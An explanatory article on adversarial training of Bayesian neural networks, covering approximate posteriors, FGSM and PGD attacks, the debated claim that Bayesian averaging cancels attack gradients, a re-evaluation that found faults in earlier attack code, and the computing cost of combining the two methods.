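# Adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks: computing cost, approximate posteriors and robustness

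## Bayesian neural networks, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights follow a probability distribution learned from data. An ordinary neural network has a single setting of its weights and is called a *point network* when contrasted with a BNN. Adversarial training is a way to make a network harder to fool. The trainer searches for small changes to the training inputs that cause errors, then trains the network on the changed inputs. Adversarial training of a BNN takes a lot of computation because this search runs inside a statistical inference problem that has no exact solution. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting network resists attack better than an adversarially trained point network.

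### The posterior and the averaged prediction

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image, and uses its weights $w$ to compute a probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ for every possible label $y$. For a training set $D$ of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the joint probability of the labels under the weights $w$, which is the product of $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ over all the examples. Training a point network means using gradient descent to find weights with a high likelihood, usually with a penalty on large weights. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, note that the common squared penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. A prior $p(w)$ is a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data are seen. A point network can therefore have a prior too, but it keeps no record of the other weight settings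 that would have fitted the data nearly as well.

That record is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the training data. Bayes' rule defines it:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

A BNN makes its predictions by averaging over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Suppose that only two weight settings fit the data, equally well, and that the task is to say whether an image shows a 3. On a clearly written 3, both settings give a probability of 0.95, and so does their average. On an odd scrawl, one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, so the average is 0.5. A point network would use only one of the settings, so it would be confident about the scrawl whichever one it used. Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a prediction is. For the scrawl, the averaged prediction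 has an entropy of 1 bit, while each setting's own prediction has about 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between the settings. This disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and the rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split depends on the chosen model class and is not a property of the data themselves.

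Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network of useful size. They run over every possible setting of all the weights, and they have no closed-form solution because the weights act through many layers of nonlinear functions. Evaluating them on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values per weight require $10^k$ evaluations for $k$ weights, and ResNet-18, a modest image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Practitioners therefore use an approximate posterior, a tractable distribution or a set of samples that stands in for the true one. They draw $S$ complete sets of weights from it and average the $S$ predictions.

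### The ELBO and other approximations

Variational inference turns the search for an approximate posterior into an optimisation problem. The user picks a family of simple distributions $q_\theta(w)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

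$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \log p(D) - \mathrm{ELBO}(\theta),$$

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_\theta}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

The intractable term $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so maximising the ELBO brings $q_\theta$ as close to the posterior as its family allows. The divergence on the left cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(D)$, which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. The first term of the ELBO rewards fit to the data, averaged over weights drawn from $q_\theta$, and the second penalises the distance of $q_\theta$ from the prior.

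Blundell and colleagues made this practical for neural networks with their method, Bayes by Backprop. They used a mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent, and gave each weight a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To draw a weight, the algorithm samples standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and sets $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$. With the noise held fixed, the loss is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so backpropagation can compute gradients for both. A single draw gives a gradient estimate that is noisy but correct on average. The method doubles the number of parameters, but its main weakness is the independence assumption. In *ADV-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the weights within a convolutional filter seem to be highly correlated, but they use the mean-field form because it is simple and fast.

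Other methods strike different balances between how much computation they need and how closely they match the true posterior. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units during prediction as well as training, and treats each random pattern as a draw of the weights. Particle methods train several weight settings, called particles, together so that as a group they represent the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of weights under simulated physical dynamics, guided by gradients over the whole training set, and the distribution of its samples approaches the true posterior as the run gets longer. HMC is the reference standard, but Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling from a good starting point now takes roughly as long as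 the initial optimisation, and they cite successful runs of newer samplers on networks with tens of millions of weights.

### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input changed within a small radius so that the model makes a mistake. The threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The change to the input, $\delta$, must have a norm no larger than the radius $\varepsilon$ under the chosen norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the $L_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

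The two norms permit different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values per image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Changing them all by 8 steps gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. An attacker with an $L_2$ radius of 1.74 could instead turn a single pixel from black to white, which changes its three colour values by 1 each and has a length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A network that is robust at one radius in one norm may therefore not be robust to attacks in the other.

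A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through the model. For a BNN, the attacker has the approximate posterior but not the random draws that the network will use at prediction time. An attacker without this access can build adversarial examples on a substitute network and transfer them, usually with less success. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step white-box attack, and 64.2% when the same attack used an independently trained copy of the network.

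### FGSM and PGD

An attacker wants the allowed change that raises the loss $L(w, x, y)$ the most, where the loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big).$$

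To illustrate the step, suppose a logistic classifier has weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and the input $(0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$ has a positive true label. The score is $1.0 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0$, which gives a probability of 0.73. The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient with respect to the input has signs $(-, +, -)$. Adding $\varepsilon = 0.1$ times these signs gives the attacked input $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, which lowers the score to 0.65 and the probability to 0.66.

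The drop of 0.35 equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. It does little harm here, but with 300 inputs instead of three, and weights of the same average size, it would be 35. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as many tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction, and argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the exact worst case. On a classifier separating handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

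In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, and one large step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For example, the first input above has a clean value of 0.5 and limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Steps of 0.04 lower it to 0.46 and then 0.42. The next step would lower it to 0.38, so the projection sets it to 0.40. Under an $L_2$ radius, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens any total change that exceeds the radius.

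PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input either. To test how far it falls short, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Isolated worse inputs may still exist, and more searching does find some. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and radius, is therefore an upper estimate that a stronger search may lower.

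### Training against the worst input

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples mixed with clean ones. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, a minimum over weights of a maximum over inputs:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice each training step runs PGD on a minibatch and then updates the weights on the resulting inputs. The quality of the inner search matters a great deal, as their results for one large CIFAR-10 network at an $L_\infty$ radius of 8/255 make plain:

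| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples produced a robust network, but it lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and required several extra gradient computations per update.

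### Why the bad input can stay fixed

The worst input depends on the weights, and a weight update might seem to require differentiating through the whole search. Danskin's theorem removes that need. Write $\phi(w) = \max_\delta L(w, x+\delta, y)$ for the loss at the worst input. If the allowed region is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in $w$, and a single worst change $\delta^*$ exists, then

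$$\nabla \phi(w) = \nabla_w L(w, x + \delta^*, y).$$

The trainer can find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights, as though the perturbed input were ordinary data. A small change in the weights may also shift the worst input, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because, near a maximum, the loss is flat in the directions in which that input can move.

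Real networks violate the conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that common activation functions have kinks and that PGD finds only approximate maxima, but relied on the observation that the training loss still fell steadily. They also stated a corollary that when several inputs tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at any one of them reduces the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) refuted this corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*.

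The difficulty appears even with two weights. Suppose two inputs have equally high loss, with gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. A step along $(-1, -1)$ lowers the loss on the first input but raises it on the second, so the worst-case loss rises. A step along $(0, -1)$ lowers both. Latorre and colleagues look for such directions by combining the gradients of several adversarial examples in the proportions that make the combined vector shortest, which here are two thirds of the first gradient and one third of the second. On CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common rescaling of activations). Plain PGD training still did better on the more usual architecture with kinked activations and batch normalisation, and current theory does not explain why.

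A poor search can also stall training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-weight example with loss $\max(wx, 0)^2$ and inputs allowed between −1 and 1. At $w = 1$ the worst input is $x = 1$, where the loss is 1 and its gradient in $w$ is 2. The gradient with respect to the input vanishes at $x = 0$, so a search can stop there, where the gradient in $w$ is also zero. The weight then doesn't change, although the true worst-case loss is still 1. Less extreme failures are more common. The update reduces the loss at the input the search found, but not necessarily at worse inputs it missed. A BNN adds another source of error, since the attacker's objective is an average over weights and the trainer can only estimate that average from draws.

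### Why combine the two

One reason to train BNNs adversarially is to keep their uncertainty estimates useful under attack. A BNN can decline to classify an input when the entropy of its averaged prediction exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues found that simple attacks defeat this check in BNNs without adversarial training, although they grant it is plausible in principle that the check would catch adversarial examples, which differ from the training data. An attacker can also target the uncertainty directly. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), attacks on a small variational BNN trained on MNIST pushed its predictions towards high entropy, which would make a system reject ordinary digits. If adversarial training could keep the entropy informative, a BNN would offer a benefit that robust accuracy alone does not measure.

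The other motive is the hope that random weights make attacks harder. A change tuned to one weight draw may fail on the next, so the attacker has to find a single change that fools most draws. Liu and colleagues stated this hope when they combined adversarial training with a mean-field BNN. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reported that neither dropout nor model averaging significantly reduced vulnerability to adversarial examples, which was evidence against relying on averaging alone. Liu and colleagues kept the inner search, running PGD with newly sampled weights at every step before each update of the means and standard deviations.

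## Whether a Bayesian neural network resists attack without adversarial training

If Bayesian inference made a network robust by itself, adversarial training would be unnecessary. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such robustness. They argued that in an idealised limit the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow averages to zero over the posterior, and they reported experiments in which PGD did almost no damage to ordinary BNNs. The theory still holds under its assumptions, but Feng and colleagues traced the apparent robustness in the experiments to faults in the attack code.

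### Why the gradients cancel

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Carbone and colleagues start by modelling that part as a smooth surface, the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker can move an input along the surface or off it.

With unlimited data, training a sufficiently wide network brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface where the data lie. Because the loss is then constant along the surface, any remaining gradient is perpendicular to the surface and points to where no data constrain the network. A network with perfect accuracy can therefore still have adversarial examples.

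A small example shows how averaging affects the remaining gradient. Each input has two values, all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the networks have the output $(x_1 + x_2)/2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$. On the line the second term is zero, so every value of $c$ fits the data equally well. If an attacker raises $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $x_2$ by 0.1, the output rises by 1 when $c = 5$ and falls by 1 when $c = -5$. A point network has a single value of $c$, which an attacker can exploit. A posterior with a wide symmetric prior gives 5 and −5 the same weight, so the gradients of their second terms cancel in the average.

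Carbone and colleagues showed that, in the limit, every network has such a partner at almost any data point. The partner is another set of weights with the same outputs on the surface and the opposite gradient in directions off it. For the gradients to cancel, the posterior must also give both sets of weights equal probability. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), the journal version by the same six researchers, describes the earlier cancellation claim as a conjecture and proves it under more specific conditions.

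Their proof uses the fact that a BNN with independent Gaussian priors approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a covariance function $K(x, x')$ sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. For regression, the posterior mean is a weighted sum over the training inputs:

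$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

The coefficients $a_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. If the covariance depends on the dot product of the two inputs, $K(x, x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$, the slope of the mean in a direction $v$ is

$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i).$$

Suppose the data manifold is a linear subspace (a flat surface through the origin) and $v$ is perpendicular to it. Then $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every training input, so the sum is zero. The covariance of a wide, fully connected network also depends on $x \cdot x$, but the slope of that term along $v$ is $2\,v \cdot x$, which is zero when $x$ is on the surface. A similar argument covers binary classification. The gradient perpendicular to the surface is therefore zero for a training set of any size. Unlimited data matter for the gradient along the surface, which vanishes only if the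 loss is close to zero everywhere on it.

### What the theorem does not cover

Every practical BNN has finite width, finite data and, almost always, an approximate posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged having no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limit. The flat surface is also an idealisation. On a curved surface the perpendicular direction changes from place to place, so $v \cdot x_i$ is not zero for every training input. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately, but they do not prove it. They reason that with many covariance functions only nearby training inputs affect a prediction.

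The theorem also covers only the gradient at the data point itself, while an attacker can use any point within the radius. If the output in the example above is the score of a logistic classifier, both networks give the input (2, 2) a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and the averaged gradient there is zero. At (2.3, 1.7) their scores are 5 and −1, and the averaged probability falls to 0.63. The predicted label stays the same in this symmetric case, but the probability does not. An attack that begins from a random point inside the radius starts away from the surface, where the averaged gradient need not be zero.

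An attacker can also do without gradients. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), two of whom had worked on the original theorem, tested such attacks in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their strongest method against networks trained with HMC was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate changes, recombines those that raise the loss most and mutates some of the results. It found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that had survived gradient attacks. These images were already vulnerable, but the gradient attacks had missed them because the gradient was uninformative.

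### The experiments that reported robustness

The cancellation does appear in a setting built to match the theory. In the preprint of the journal paper, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a regression problem whose inputs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. With 16 hidden neurons, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.056 for a BNN trained with HMC and 0.43 for a point network. With 512 neurons, it was 0.013 and 0.12. The gradient shrank with width in both networks, but the point network's stayed several times larger.

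Carbone and colleagues trained one BNN with HMC and another with variational inference on MNIST. The HMC network had about 1.8 million weights, well above the few hundred thousand that Feng and colleagues consider practical for HMC, so it is uncertain how well its samples represented the true posterior. In both networks, the gradient averaged over weight draws shrank as the number of draws grew, and settled near zero by about 100 draws. The researchers noted that a small gradient does not stop FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so they also ran the attacks on 500 images at an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.1, with the gradient averaged over 250 draws. Accuracy under PGD was 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for variational inference.

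Carbone and colleagues also tried adding or subtracting 0.1 at random from every pixel. This lowered the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, so random noise did more harm than PGD. They took the result as confirmation that the gradients carried no useful information. But it also shows that PGD overestimated the network's robustness. The random changes were within the allowed radius, so the true robust accuracy could not have been above 85.0%.

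The preprint of the journal paper reports more modest MNIST results at the same radius, for networks with one hidden layer. Under PGD, accuracy was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for a point network. The attack still averaged gradients, now over 50 draws. Bortolussi and colleagues also tested the networks with ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients, and again found the BNNs more robust. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small differences in the output, so it is a weak check on a network whose gradient is uninformative. Yuan and colleagues had already found that ZOO did about as well as PGD against HMC networks on MNIST, while the genetic algorithm did much better.

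### Three faults in the attack

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the reported MNIST figures and found that three faults had weakened the attack.

The code applied softmax twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores as input and applies softmax itself, but a BNN's output is already an average of probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and each probability of 0 into 0.085. The loss is then nearly the same for a confident prediction as for an uncertain one, which weakens the attack.

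The next fault was numerical overflow. The trained networks produced scores so large that the softmax calculation exceeded the range of the computer's arithmetic, and the computed gradient was exactly zero for a large fraction of the images. The attack fails on these images because it uses the gradient to change them. The zero gradients look like the cancellation that the theorem predicts, but they result from overflow rather than from averaging over a posterior.

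Finally, the code averaged the loss gradients of the separate draws instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The two differ when the draws disagree. Suppose one draw gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. An attack on the averaged prediction puts 99% of the weight on the first draw, which still classifies the input correctly. Averaging the gradients weights both draws equally, even though the second is already wrong. In the theoretical limit, all draws agree at the data point and the two gradients point the same way, so the difference matters only for real networks.

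Feng and colleagues removed the extra softmax and attacked the averaged prediction. They also divided the scores by 100 while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the original network. The results on MNIST were very different:

| Inference method | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, reported | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
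| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original attack used a radius of 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD, whereas Feng and colleagues ran the corrected attack for 40 steps and give its radius as 0.3, so some of the fall must come from the larger radius. But the faults seem to have mattered a great deal even at 0.1. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients again in code that Wicker and colleagues released in 2021. With those faults, the code gave HMC a robust accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.1 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

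Feng and colleagues question whether the mathematical analysis in the infinite limit explains how trained networks behave, but they say they do not contest the analysis itself. Their criticism also does not affect the regression experiment, because it involved neither a softmax nor an attack. The re-evaluation does remove the evidence that BNNs trained on images resist a competent white-box attack. The 2025 journal version, accepted on 30 March 2024, does not reply to the criticism or cite *Attacking Bayes*.

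### Comparison with point networks

Feng and colleagues also trained BNNs of their own with four inference methods, one of which was function-space variational inference, which works with the functions that the weights produce and not the weights themselves. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Each attack step used 10 weight draws and each prediction used 100. Accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was as follows:

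| Network | MNIST, radius 0.3 | FashionMNIST, radius 0.1 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Point network | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

All of these figures are below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. On CIFAR-10, every network had a clean accuracy between 93% and 95%, and the BNNs and the point network were within about half a percentage point of each other under PGD. The BNNs looked more robust under FGSM, a weaker attack, where they kept between 26% and 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 24% for the point network.

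The radii in the table are large enough to break any ordinary network, so a modest advantage for BNNs could go unseen. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller radii and with varied training settings. They found no marked advantage for BNNs, but robust accuracy at these radii depended heavily on the random seed and on choices such as the learning rate, so a comparison of one BNN with one point network at a radius of 0.1, like the one in the 2022 preprint, is weak evidence.

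The tests provide less evidence about an exact posterior. HMC required too much computation for CIFAR-10, so Feng and colleagues ran it only on a network with about 100,000 weights. The run they describe used 10,000 training images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, which is short for HMC. They leave open how a larger network trained with HMC would behave.

### Other errors, and how to avoid them

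The same review found mistakes in two other papers that had reported robustness. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a penalty during training to make BNNs robust. Their test attacked a single random weight draw and used a PGD step size of 10,000, so each step pushed pixels to the edge of the allowed range. The step is usually smaller than the radius. At a radius of 0.16, where they had reported the largest benefit, corrections lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%. In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty could reveal adversarial images of cats and dogs. Their code left batch normalisation in training mode, so statistics shared within each group of test images could help tell the groups apart. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to the range 0 to 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255, which destroyed most of their content. With these errors and another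 double softmax corrected, detection was no better than chance.

From these cases Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations. An evaluator should attack the loss of the averaged prediction, check for a double softmax, and keep the normalisation layers fixed while leaving random components such as dropout switched on. The evaluator should also watch the gradients throughout the attack, since they should never fall to zero. If a network seems robust, the evaluator should increase the radius. If it still resists, the evaluator should look for uninformative gradients, for example by attacking a point network whose weights come from the posterior. When PGD fails, the evaluator should turn to AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. Finally, the evaluator should design the attack around the whole system, including any use it makes of uncertainty.

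### Whether a different prior helps

The theorem assumes a prior that expresses little preference among weights, so practical BNNs may fail because of a poor choice of prior. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, varied the prior directly, although for a different reason. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A prior with a small variance favours small weights, which give the network a small Lipschitz constant. If the constant is small enough, a small change to the input cannot fool the network. They proved that, under a mean-field approximation, their bound on this constant for the averaged prediction falls as the prior variance falls.

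They then trained small BNNs on 5,000 images from MNIST. They attacked each network in three ways at a radius of 0.1 and reported the strongest result. Two attacks followed the averaged gradient, starting from a random point because the gradient might be zero at the original image. The third ran ordinary PGD on a single network with the posterior means as its weights.

| Prior variance | Clean accuracy | Estimated $L_\infty$ Lipschitz constant | Loss under attack | Accuracy under attack |
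|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 28.4 | 3.6 | 23.6% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 55.8 | 6.6 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 224.7 | 18.5 | 20.5% |

The smallest variance produced a network that gave the same answer for every image. Among the useful networks, a lower variance reduced the Lipschitz constant and the loss under attack, but accuracy peaked at the middle setting. The loss depends on how confident the wrong answers are, so it can fall while the number of wrong answers rises. On FashionMNIST, accuracy under attack stayed between 6% and 9% at every setting.

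Widening the prior, which the theorem suggests should help, did not produce robustness either, although a small mean-field network is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The best MNIST figure, 30.9%, is well below the 93.8% that Carbone and colleagues reported for variational inference on the same dataset at the same radius. The networks and training sets differed, but the gap is further evidence that the original attack was too weak.

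## Where the computing cost comes from

Ordinary BNNs trained on images do not withstand a competent attack, so a robust BNN needs adversarial training. Nearly all the extra computing consists of repeated passes. A pass runs the network forwards on one minibatch with one set of weights to get the loss, then backwards to get a gradient. The number of passes per weight update is a measure of a method's computing that does not depend on the hardware or the size of the network.

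### Counting passes

Standard training of a point network takes 1 pass per update to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Adversarial training with PGD first perturbs the inputs over $K$ steps, each of which takes a pass to compute the gradient with respect to the input. Updating the weights on the resulting adversarial examples takes one more pass, for a total of $K + 1$. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training of point networks, lists the same figures: 1 pass for standard training, 2 for FGSM, 3 for two-step PGD and 11 for ten-step PGD.

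Suppose the trainer of a BNN averages the gradient over $M$ weight draws at each attack step and over $S$ draws in the weight update. The cost is then

$$KM + S.$$

With $M = 1$ and a fresh draw at every step, the attack is one-draw PGD. A larger $M$ gives averaged PGD. The weight update often uses $S = 1$.

A joint attack on $P$ particles searches for one input that fools the whole group. Each of the $K$ attack steps takes one pass through every particle, and updating the particles takes one more pass each, for a total of $P(K + 1)$ passes. Attacking each particle separately takes the same number.

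A trainer can also generate separate adversarial examples for each weight draw. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, do this because their attacker may know the weights, so the attack depends on the draw. Each draw takes $K$ passes for the attack and one for the update, so $S$ draws take $S(K + 1)$ passes. They train several of their networks on one-step attacks, which take only 2 passes per draw, including the update.

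An example training run has $K = 10$ and lasts 100 epochs, where an epoch is one complete pass through the training data. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, each epoch has 391 updates and the whole run has 39,100.

| Method | Formula | Passes per update | Passes in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point network, standard training | 1 | 1 | 39,100 |
| Point network, adversarial training | $K+1$ | 11 | 430,100 |
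| BNN, $M = 1$, $S = 1$ | $KM+S$ | 11 | 430,100 |
| BNN, $M = 10$, $S = 1$ | $KM+S$ | 101 | 3,949,100 |
| Ten particles, joint attack | $P(K+1)$ | 110 | 4,301,000 |
| BNN, ten draws with an attack each | $S(K+1)$ | 110 | 4,301,000 |

Averaging ten draws in a BNN without adversarial training takes 10 passes per update, and adversarial training of a point network takes 11. Combining the two can take 110, because the averaging happens inside the attack loop and each of the 11 passes is repeated for all ten draws. With one draw per step, an adversarially trained BNN requires 11 passes, the same as the point network.

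### Why the same method can look cheap or prohibitive

Researchers describe the computing cost of adversarially training BNNs very differently, mostly because they use different values of $M$. Liu and colleagues use one-draw PGD and report that the total training time "does not increase much" compared with a point network, which agrees with the count of 11 for both. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, hold that a reliable gradient needs several draws and describe the computational cost as greatly increased.

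Each extra draw per attack step adds $K$ passes. With ten steps and $S = 1$, the total is 11 passes for one draw per step, 21 for two, 51 for five and 101 for ten. Each extra draw in the weight update adds only one pass, so raising $S$ from 1 to 10 while keeping $M = 1$ increases the total from 11 to 20. Using more draws to steady the weight gradient therefore takes much less computation than using them to steady the attack.

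### From passes to running time

Counting an attack step as a full pass overstates the computation it needs. An attack step and a weight update both run the network forwards and carry gradients back through its layers, but the weight update must also compute a gradient for every weight, which takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward computation. By this estimate, an attack step needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of a full pass.

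Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, measured an even lower figure. They timed ordinary adversarial training of a point network on MNIST, using one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, and found that an epoch took

$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \ \text{seconds}.$$

A standard epoch took 5.4 seconds and an epoch with ten attack steps took 32.3 seconds, so each attack step added about half the time of a standard epoch. The ten-step epoch therefore took six times as long as a standard one, whereas counting each step as a full pass gives eleven. If an attack step counts as half a pass, the figures of 11, 101 and 110 in the table become 6, 51 and 60. This reduces the estimated computation for every adversarial method relative to standard training, but it hardly changes the comparison between a BNN and an adversarially trained point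 network. The BNN with $M = 10$ needs 8.5 times as much computation as the point network instead of 9.2.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports timings for a larger network, PreActResNet-18, which is a close relative of ResNet-18. A full run of PGD adversarial training took 36.6 minutes on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and 230 minutes on Tiny-ImageNet-200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. If the same multipliers applied, a BNN with ten draws per attack step would take between five and six hours on CIFAR-100 and around 34 hours on Tiny-ImageNet-200. Most research groups can manage one run of that length, but they may not be able to manage dozens.

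Parallel hardware can reduce the running time. The draws within an attack step are independent, so ten graphics cards could compute ten gradients at once. The steps have to run in sequence because each starts where the previous one ended. With enough cards, averaged PGD could take little longer than one-draw PGD, although the cards would still do the same total amount of computing as a single card running averaged PGD.

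A single card offers less scope for this. When Däubener and colleagues raised the number of draws in ten-step PGD from 1 to 15, the time to attack a batch rose about 12-fold on MNIST and 14-fold on FashionMNIST. Their timings also suggest that the number of passes is a fair measure of computing time. On MNIST, ten steps with one draw took 699 milliseconds, and one step with ten draws took 614. Fixed overheads matter more in short attacks. FGSM's time rose ninefold, from 122 milliseconds with one draw to 1,128 with 20, because roughly 70 milliseconds of each figure did not depend on the number of draws.

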